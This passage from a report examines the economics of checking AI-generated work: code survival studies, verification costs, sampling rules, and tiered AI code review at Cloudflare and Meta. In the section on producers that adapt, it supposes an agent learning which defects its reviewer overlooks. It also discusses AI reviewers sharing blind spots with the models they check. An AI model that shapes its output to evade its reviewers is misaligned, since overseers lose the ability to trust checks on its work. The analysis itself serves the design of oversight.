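Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure survival. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed the same lines in 88 different ways.

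The share of an agent's work that lasts depends partly on whether we count lines or pull requests. Suppose an agent merges ten pull requests, one with 1,000 lines and nine with 10 lines each, and somebody soon rewrites the large one. About 8% of the agent's lines last, compared with 90% of its pull requests.

Analysts also have to choose whether to treat lines as independent. When an engineer reorganises a project, one decision may change 5,000 lines. Counting this as 5,000 separate events makes the result look far more certain than it is.

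The result for Devin, the one agent in the study that works without close human supervision, depended on this second choice. In comparisons across projects that treated every line as independent, people modified Devin's code significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to 3 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

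The result for agents supervised by a developer was more stable. Their code survived longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain, and the choice of method mostly changed the size of the difference. Most of this code came from GitHub Copilot, so the finding may not apply to other agents.

The reasons a study finds for code changes also depend on how it classifies them. Three language models found no difference between people's reasons for modifying Devin's code and their reasons for modifying human-written code. Simple keyword rules suggested a difference, but they agreed poorly with people who had read the changes, and the language models agreed with those people much better. Xia and Miller's finding about extra bug fixes also depended on how the analysis classified each change.

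People made most of the later modifications to agents' code under every counting method the researchers used. When an agent modified such code, it was almost always code that the same agent had written.

A line of code may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it, so long survival doesn't prove quality. At the shop, an engineer reverted the agent's correction to the sales report within a month, while the old script that caused the double payment had survived for years.

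## When checking costs more than producing

An engineer can write a line of code in seconds but may not learn for years whether it was good. Waiting for an outcome is often the greatest burden in checking.

An artifact's production cost is the time and money it takes to make, and its verification cost is the time and money it takes to establish that it is acceptable. Verification cost has four parts, shown here with invented figures for the shop's pull request.

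| Part | What it involves | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the work | Reading the change and whatever it affects | 10 minutes for the two lines, an hour with the payment process |
| Running it | Tests, or a trial on real data | 15 minutes on a server |
| Judging it | Deciding whether the result is what the shop wanted | 5 minutes |
| Waiting for feedback | The time until events show whether it was right | Up to a month, until the next payment |

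If the agent wrote the change in six minutes, checking it took longer than producing it, even though the engineer ignored the payment process. Each part also needs its own remedy. A faster server shortens the tests but doesn't make payment day come sooner. Replaying last month's payments with the new code would have taken minutes and avoided a wait of weeks.

### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the capacity to check work, rather than to produce it, will limit how much people gain from AI.

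1. Producing work gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.
2. Checking work doesn't keep pace, because it takes human time and experience.
3. AI checkers can't close the gap, because they share blind spots with the AI systems they check.
4. A company that profits from cheap work and bears only part of the harm when it fails will use work that nobody has checked.

They conclude that faulty work will build up unseen while measured output rises.

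Their formula for the cost of checking one task is

w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the truth about the work comes out, and S is the checker's experience. The formula charges for the whole wait because the checker remains responsible for the outcome until then.

Suppose a company will spend at most £100 on checking a task and employs a checker with an experience level of 4 at £60 an hour. It can afford to check work whose outcome becomes clear within 6.7 hours (100 × 4/60). A checker with twice the experience would double that limit at the same wage, but at £150 an hour the limit would fall to 5.3 hours. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen in the most demanding fields, where experts' wages may rise faster than their speed.

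Comparing both costs with what a company is willing to pay gives four zones of work. The zone names come from the paper, and the examples are invented.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for AI to do | Safe Industrial Zone: making a program faster without changing its output | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a ten-year business strategy |
| Cheaper for a person to do | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: building trust between two feuding families |

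More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a loss of human experience moves them from left to right. Catalini and colleagues expect both. They expect experience to be lost because juniors learn to check work by first doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Experts who correct an AI system also produce training data that helps it replace them.

### How well the premises hold

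The first premise has good support in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed early users of Claude Code and found that their output rose sharply again after Anthropic released a better model. But even when an artifact is cheap to produce, an acceptable one may not be. Kirgis and colleagues commissioned two research papers from agents, budgeting $3,000 per paper for model use, and expert graders rejected both.

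The second premise is partly true by definition. Once a program can perform a check, such as running a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count that check as production. They use "checking" only for what nobody has yet managed to measure, so it depends on people. It is unclear how much of the checking that matters falls into this remainder, and their model doesn't estimate it. The wait t also isn't fixed, as the replay of last month's payments shows. The paper itself lists better monitoring tools as one of three forces that could close the gap, along with practice in simulations, which could rebuild human experience, and AI systems that become more cautious when supervision weakens.

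The model's third premise is too strong as stated. In the model, replacing human checkers with AI makes systems drift away from what people want much faster, because the AI writer and the AI checker make the same errors. Measured correlations between AI models' errors are substantial but well below 1, so a second AI model usually still catches some of the first one's errors. Adding an AI reviewer does harm mainly when it leads people to check less.

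Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different reason for caution. They asked models to judge a proposed answer and, in separate trials, to solve the same problem after being shown that answer. On logic problems, when models had correctly rejected an answer, they still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. A correct rejection changed the model's behaviour most where checking took the least work. The twelve models included versions of Llama and Qwen, so stronger agents may do better. Still, having a program block rejected work is safer than trusting the agent to act on a verdict, even its own.

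The fourth premise depends on who pays for failures. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep hiring experts where failures are expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, each company pays the full cost of its own checks, while its competitors also benefit from the resulting tools and safety knowledge. At the company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but automated reviewers covered most of them, so work that no person reviewed may still have had some automated checks.

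The prediction about lost experience is the hardest to test so far. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fall could leave fewer experienced checkers in ten years, but it isn't evidence of a shortage now.

The argument is convincing for work whose faults take years to appear, but much weaker for work that a program or a quick trial can test.

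### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

Checking code can take less compute than writing it. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, found many known serious bugs with far fewer tokens than it takes to write the code. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong may take only one good guess at the flaw and a test of that guess. Using more tokens for the review mostly reduced false alarms.

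The test covered only known bugs, so it can't show how many unknown ones a short review misses. If a longer review reports a new bug, a person has to decide whether it is real, and the token count doesn't include that time. The advantage was also weaker on AI-written code.

Accepting good work can also take more effort than rejecting bad work. Suppose a change could fail in 20 ways. If it fails in one of them, a reviewer who guesses well finds the fault with the first test. If the change is correct, the reviewer has to think of all 20 and rule each one out, and may overlook one, as the shop's engineer overlooked the payment file.

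Some answers come with a certificate, which is information that lets anyone confirm the answer with far less effort than it took to find. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone can then confirm the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows rapidly for longer numbers.

| Artifact | Certificate | What remains unchecked |
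|---|---|---|
| Factorization | The factors | Whether the factors are themselves prime |
| Formal proof | The proof term, which a kernel checks | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Report of a crash | An input that triggers it | Whether the crash matters |
| Ten-year forecast | None | Everything, until the ten years have passed |
| A codebase's maintainability | None | How hard future changes will be |

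If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, whether it happens ten years later is little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. It takes about 84 such predictions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time. With that many, the 10-point difference is twice the typical variation due to chance.

Maintainability is similarly hard to check, because nobody knows yet which changes the code will need. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a review of evidence on coding agents, describes a study in which developers sped up at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. A check on the day of the merge would have recorded the gain in speed but missed the lasting increase in complexity.

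A quick check can also miss errors. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the answer is 127. Multiplying and adding only the last digits shows that the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a more serious case, in which an agent's scientific software passed its numerical tests and only the supervising physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid.

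### When good results become rare

Each new result takes more checking as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives a mathematical model of an AI system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and then trains on them. The system finds the easy results first, so the share of candidates that are both correct and new keeps falling.

Suppose the system's owner wants at most one in ten newly accepted results to be wrong. If the check accepts every correct result and all other candidates are wrong, the highest false acceptance rate that meets this target is as follows.

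| Candidates that are correct and new | Highest tolerable false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% |

A check that wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates is good enough at the start, but when only one candidate in a thousand is correct and new, it accepts about ten wrong results for each right one. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Training can make it worse, because accepting wrong results may lead the system to generate more like them.

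The number of candidates needed also grows faster than the number of discoveries. In the model, finding D different results takes a number of candidates proportional to D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries require 100 times as many candidates. The model assumes that if results are ranked from easiest to hardest, the chance of generating a result falls as a power of its rank. A person can improve the odds by pointing the system towards a more promising area.

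If a laboratory has a budget of £1,000 and each candidate costs 1p to generate and £1 to check, it can process 990 candidates. Free generation would raise this to only 1,000, while cutting the cost of a check to 10p would raise it to about 9,100. When checking costs so much more than generating, verification limits discovery, and the contamination trap means that each check has to become more careful, and so probably more expensive, as the search continues.

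### If production became instant

When the same person produces and checks the work, checking time limits how much automating production can increase their output. Suppose an engineer spends 70% of the week producing and 30% checking. If production becomes instant and each artifact needs as much checking as before, the engineer can spend the whole week checking and finish 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as much work.

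More generally, if checking takes a share c of the time and production becomes s times faster, output grows by a factor of

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s).

| Time spent on checking | Production twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |

For an engineer who now spends 30% of the week checking, producing work ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain, because checking time limits the overall speedup to 3.3 times. After that, faster checking matters more. Halving the checking time per artifact would raise the limit to 6.7 times. But if AI-written work takes 50% longer to check than the engineer's own, the limit drops from 3.3 to 2.2 times.

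The limit applies to each person's output at a constant standard of checking. A company can exceed it by hiring more reviewers, automating checks or checking less. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had worked the same hours and given every line as much attention as before, checking could have taken at most an eighth of their time in 2024. That seems low, so they probably now spend less time on each line and leave some of the checking to automated reviewers. Lines of code are a rough measure, though, because a wordy program doesn't take proportionally longer to check.

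### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from AI remains at the end of the process. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of a project that others can use.

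| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent supervised in real time | Agent working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

The widely quoted comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The two totals don't cover the same tools, because the one for releases excludes agents working alone, which can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times as much as releases.

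Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, and fitted a model to the autocomplete figures. If one stage produces A times as much while people put the same effort into the next stage, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

1 / ∛(0.75/A³ + 0.25).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts that developers will change 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times, through commits, pull requests and projects, gives 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. Even if A were infinite at the first stage, releases would rise by only about 9%. Agents supervised in real time raised releases by 20%, so under this model they must also help with stages after writing code.

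In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean extra code can't replace any human effort. Demirer and colleagues call the estimate suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five results, assumed every stage works alike and held human effort constant. An engineer who saves time on writing can spend it on review, so the earlier arithmetic allows larger gains.

Several other things could explain part of the gap.

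- Agents write longer code for the same task. This inflates the count of lines, but it can't easily explain why commits grew so much more than releases.
- Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers tested this with Docker, a widely used tool without AI, and found 23% more commits among its adopters, far fewer than with coding agents.
- Software takes time to finish. The effect on releases built up gradually, so it may not have reached its full size after 30 weeks.
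- The release figures cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 people, compared with 17,346 for commits. Anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time is missing.
- One release can contain more than another. A team that publishes every month may put three times as many improvements into each version without publishing more often.

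Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, but by about 1% or less among users of GitHub's supervised agent and of Codex. People who chose Claude Code may differ from those who chose the other tools, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is best.

The gap is therefore good evidence that something after the writing of code limits releases, but it doesn't show that checking is the cause. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes the researchers as saying that developers still have to "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit", and only part of that is verification. Demand may be another limit, one that even perfect automated checking wouldn't remove. The researchers found more new apps in three of four software marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

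Estimates of the gain in code itself also differ widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% is the effect of that level of use across developers, while Demirer and colleagues measured changes among people who adopted particular tools.

### One author, many readers

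An author works out the structure of an argument once, but everyone who checks it has to reconstruct that structure. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) lists what the reader of a research paper has to do: find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, judge the methods, and check that the evidence supports the claims. Prose makes this slow because it puts everything in a single reading order. A limitation in the last section may undermine a claim in the first, with nothing in the text linking the two.

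Writing a plausible paper used to take months, which discouraged many people from submitting careless work. Ma argues that AI has removed this deterrent without making checking comparably easy. Better models alone won't solve this, because people who only want another publication can keep using whatever produces passable papers. In October 2025, the main preprint archive for computer science shifted some of the work back to authors by requiring survey articles to pass peer review before it would accept them.

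Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper. This is a graph whose nodes are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links show which nodes support or contradict others. A reader who doubts one claim can follow its links without reconstructing the whole argument, and different people can check different parts.

Making the graph takes expert judgement, so it saves time overall only if enough people use it. Suppose an author spends six hours on a blueprint that saves each reader who checks the paper half an hour. It would take 12 readers to save as much time as the author spent. Three peer reviewers would save only an hour and a half between them, while 100 readers would save 50 hours. But the author does all the work and the readers get the benefit, so few authors are likely to do it unless journals or employers require it. Ma has built a prototype, but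 the size of the saving is still a guess.

The same reasoning applies to code. If the agent at the shop had listed everything that used the sales report, later reviewers would not have had to repeat the search, and the engineer could have seen the payment file in the list.

A model can produce a tidy graph as easily as tidy prose, and the graph can still be incomplete. A blueprint of the paper on the email model could link its claim of 83% accuracy to the fourth training run and leave out the other seven. If the format required authors to attach every run from the log, a reader could see in seconds that the claim relied on one run out of eight.

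## How much checking is worth paying for

A company can sensibly spend $40 checking a change that an agent wrote for 50 cents, because the value of a check depends on the loss it prevents, not on what the work cost to make. *Quality Management Systems* describes how the engineer Joseph Juran compared the cost of inspection and prevention with the cost of defects, such as repairs, complaints and lost sales. He could show that spending more on inspection and prevention could save a larger sum on defects.

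### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that an artifact has a defect, d the chance that the check finds the defect, L the loss the company avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, defects cost p × L per artifact on average. With it, only the missed defects do harm, and they cost (1 − d) × p × L. The difference is the value of the check, so the check pays when

p × d × L > c.

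Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are defective, a reviewer finds 70% of the defects, each defect found saves $2,000, and a review costs $40. Each review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $70, which is $30 more than it costs.

False alarms reduce the gain. If the check wrongly flags a share f of the sound artifacts, and each false alarm costs A to investigate, the net gain per artifact is

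p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × A.

With f at 10% and A at $100, false alarms cost $9.50 per artifact and the net gain falls from $30 to $20.50. The review stops paying if it flags more than about 32% of the sound changes. (The formula for a single review comment weighs similar costs, but only after the review has taken place.)

The value of a check also depends on which checks came before it. If an AI review costing $2 has already caught half the defects, p falls to about 2.5%. The human review then prevents about $35 of loss, which is less than it costs, even if people and the AI reviewer miss different defects. If they tend to miss the same ones, it prevents even less.

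### When rollback is the better buy

Suppose the company can now roll back a defective change, which cuts the loss from $2,000 to $300. The review then prevents an average loss of only 0.05 × 0.7 × $300 = $10.50, so it now costs more than it saves.

| | Cost of review | Average loss from defects | Total per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Review only | $40 | $30 | $70 |
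| Rollback only | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| Both | $40 | $4.50 | $44.50 |

The table leaves out the cost of keeping rollback ready. The company could spend up to $55 per change on that before review alone became cheaper.

Rollback helps only if somebody notices the defect in time. If people notice half of the defects while a rollback still works, the average loss is $1,150, and the review prevents just over $40 in losses. So rollback can replace this review only if people notice more than about half of the defects in time.

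Rollback barely reduces L for a payment to a stranger or an email that reveals a customer's address, so the review still prevents about $70 of loss and has no cheaper substitute.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced the same decision about parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule and two of his examples. The basic rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. If inspecting a part costs k₁ and repairing a product with a bad part costs k₂, a factory should inspect every part when p, the share of parts that are bad, is above k₁/k₂ and none when p is below it.

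One company tested every integrated circuit for its televisions at 30 cents each. Only 15 circuits in 100,000 were defective, and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so each test prevented less than half a cent of loss on average. Each television had 60 circuits, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, so each check prevented 50 cents of loss on average, and the store should have checked every transaction.

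Every part has the same p, k₁ and k₂, so if inspecting one part saves money, inspecting each of the others does too, and there is no reason to inspect only half of them.

A new button colour and a new payment rule differ in both p and L. Because an agent's changes can vary this much, a company can apply Deming's rule only within a group of similar changes.

The rule also needs a stable process. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, argued that a manufacturer can't rationally predict its quality or costs until it has removed the special causes of variation, such as a badly set machine. Papadakis, who applied the rule to cases from manufacturing, points out that it assumes no batch was made while the process was out of control. Inspecting everything saved money in the cases where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that better processes would make full inspection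 unnecessary, but in several of the cases it was still needed after a long time.

L can also be hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the rule but notes that most of the loss is usually damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

### Random samples and rare disasters

Even when the rule calls for no inspection, a factory still has to inspect some parts to confirm that p hasn't risen. A random sample does this cheaply. If 5% of artifacts are defective, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one defect, because the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At $40 per review, checking 59 changes costs $2,360, compared with $400,000 for all 10,000 changes in a busy month.

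For small p, the sample needs to contain roughly 3/p artifacts.

| Share of artifacts with the defect | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These sizes assume that the reviewer recognises every defect. A reviewer who finds 70% of them needs 85 changes instead of 59.

Suppose one kind of defect affects 5% of changes and costs $2,000, and another affects one change in 10,000 and costs $1 million. Both cost an average of $100 per change. But a sample of 59 changes has a 95% chance of including the common defect and a 0.6% chance of including the rare one. Even though the averages are equal, a company with $500,000 in the bank would survive the common defect but not the rare one.

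In Baudin's car-parts example, a factory receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. Without inspection, a bad part would reach production about once every 249 days. Testing 260 parts a day would only reduce that to once every 332 days. Baudin recommends devices on the production line that check every part automatically.

### A policy in tiers

With d at 70%, the $40 human review is worth paying for when the expected loss, p × L, is more than about $57 per change.

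| Work | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Tests, security scans and an AI review | They cost so little that they pay even when L is small |
| Low-risk changes that are easy to undo | People review a random sample after release | Rollback limits the loss, and the sample shows whether p is rising |
| Changes to security, payments or widely used code | A person reviews the change and tries it on real data before release | The expected loss is above $57 |
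| Irreversible steps, such as payments and deletions | A person who understands the step approves it just before it happens | Nobody can repair the harm afterwards |

Applying the last row takes some common sense. A shop that emails 5,000 receipts a day can't have someone approve each one, and anyone who tried would soon stop reading them. Instead, a person can approve the template and set a daily limit, and the software can hold back any email that departs from the template or exceeds the limit.

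### Tiers at Cloudflare and Meta

Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, uses AI to review its engineers' code changes and reviews riskier changes in more depth. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives the costs of these reviews for a month in spring 2026.

| Tier | Changes covered | AI agents | Average cost | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | $0.20 | 24,529 |
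| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | $0.67 | 27,558 |
| Full | Larger changes, and any that touch security-sensitive files | 7 or more | $1.68 | 78,611 |

If every review had cost as much as the average full review, the bill would have been about $220,000 instead of $155,000. That difference overstates the saving, because a full review of a tiny change would cost less than average.

Cloudflare also limits false alarms. It tells each agent what not to report, and a single warning doesn't block a change. Engineers can override the system, and did so for 0.6% of changes. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, partly because it can't confirm that engineers have updated everything that depends on a changed interface.

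Meta lets some code changes merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, RADAR, which uses a machine-learning model to score each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Only the safest 5% of employees' changes qualify by default. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for approved AI tools with good safety records, probably because these tools do narrow, routine jobs such as deleting unused code.

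An AI reviewer must then judge every part of the change safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. People still review open-source code and code covered by the US law on financial reporting.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, those it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate, and engineers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects safe changes, so they should do better even if its review catches no defects. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate. The results show that Meta can identify many changes that need little human attention, but they don't show how many defects RADAR's review catches.

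Neither company sorts changes directly by whether their effects can be undone. Cloudflare relies mainly on size and file names, which are poor guides to L. The shop's two-line correction to its sales report would probably have landed in the cheapest tier, although it led the shop to overpay its suppliers. Meta's rule for financial code might have sent the correction to a person, but that person would still have had to think of the old script.

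### When nobody knows p

A company that has just started using an agent has no record from which to estimate p. Baudin uses a formula by the mathematician Laplace for this situation. If all of the first n artifacts were sound, the estimated chance that the next one is defective is

1/(n + 2).

The estimate of p is one half for a new agent and falls with every sound artifact. The $40 review in the example pays when p is above 40/1,400, or 1 in 35, and the estimate falls to 1 in 35 after 33 sound changes. The company should therefore review at least the first 33 changes, and if it finds nothing wrong, it can consider reviewing only a sample after that.

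The formula starts by treating every defect rate as equally likely, so its early estimates tend to be too high for a good agent. But a reviewer who misses 30% of defects will sometimes record a defective change as sound, which lowers the estimate. Early reviews are also worth more than p × d × L, because the company learns from them how much checking later work needs.

A good record applies only to the process that produced it. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes between estimating how many items in an existing batch are defective and deciding how to improve future output. A sample of this month's changes can be used to estimate how many of them are faulty. It predicts next month's rate only if the model, its instructions and its tasks stay much the same, so a company that installs a new model should start counting again. Meta similarly requires its AI tools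 to have gone 60 days without causing an incident.

### When the producer adapts

Checking can change both p and d, which the basic rule treats as fixed. If an agent learns which defects its reviewer overlooks, d might fall from 70% to 30%. The review would then prevent only $30 of loss, too little to justify keeping it under the rule.

That could be a mistake. Suppose p would double to 10% if nobody reviewed the agent's work. Unreviewed defects would cost $200 per change, compared with 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $70 with the weakened review. The review saves $130 per change, mostly by discouraging defects rather than finding them. To estimate the value of a check, a company has to compare the agent's behavior with and without it.

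People can also adapt to how their work is reviewed and measured. An engineer who knows that Cloudflare gives changes of up to ten lines its cheapest review could split a 100-line change into ten parts. The company that doubled its output had chosen merged pull requests as its measure of success, and He et al. warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Random sampling helps because nobody can predict which changes a person will examine. The sample should cover every tier, and reviewers should use some tests the agent has never seen.

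### One error in thousands of artifacts

Suppose a company uses one prompt to make the same kind of change in 2,000 places. There is a 5% chance that the prompt contains a mistake, which would appear in every change and cost $2,000 each time, for a total loss of $4 million. If a careful review of the first change has a 70% chance of catching the mistake, it is worth up to 0.05 × 0.7 × $4 million = $140,000. Reviewing the second change for the same mistake adds little.

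Deming's rule fails here because inspecting one artifact reveals something about all the others. The sampling table fails too, because 59 sampled changes that all come from the same prompt may count as only one independent sample.

The best approach is to thoroughly check whatever generates the work before it produces anything in bulk. Meta's engineers do this for programs that make fixed, fully specified changes, vetting each program once instead of reviewing every result. When a language model writes the changes, each can differ, so RADAR still examines them individually.

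Meta also limits how many changes can be merged per day from each prepared set of AI instructions, from 10 for some sets to 2,000 for those with strong records. If a mistake takes three days to notice, up to 30 bad changes can be merged under a limit of 10, and up to 6,000 under a limit of 2,000. The daily limit reduces L in the same way as releasing a new checkout page to a few customers first.

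### Losses that fall on other people

A company that follows the basic rule will usually count only its own losses. Suppose the $2,000 loss from a defect consists of $500 for the company and $1,500 for customers whose data leaks. The review is worth 0.05 × 0.7 × $500 = $17.50 to the company, so it skips the $40 review, even though the review is worth $70 to the company and its customers combined. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies bear the rare, extreme losses their agents cause.

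Sometimes the checking falls to people other than the one who used the AI. When someone sends an AI-written change to an open-source project, the maintainers have to review it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three quarters of those policies required a person to be involved, and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, which are rules that return some of the work to the contributor.

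Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Strict liability raises the company's L from $500 to $2,000, which makes the review worth its cost. Negligence requires a standard of care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is close to the rule in this section. A court applying Hand's test could find the company careless for skipping a $40 review that would have prevented $70 of harm.

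Deming similarly argued that letting out some defective items, which is unavoidable, isn't careless if the manufacturer keeps its process under control and has the records to prove it. For AI-produced work, the audit trail would have to provide that proof.

Liability has less effect when victims don't notice the harm or can't trace it to the company. It also can't make a company with $1 million in assets pay for $100 million of damage. The company's L is capped at $1 million, so the company will check too little for errors that could cause more damage than that.

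Insurance can help with the last problem, particularly if the law requires it, because an insurer has more money and a reason to care about large losses. If a review cuts expected claims by $70 per change, the insurer can offer companies that do it a discount of up to $70, and any discount above $40 makes the review worthwhile. But if the premium is the same for everyone, an insured company has less reason to check than an uninsured one. The insurer therefore needs evidence that the reviews took place, and can also leave part of each loss with the company. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed outcomes and taking on the risk themselves.

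Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $1 million a year and will rarely pay more than $2 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other.
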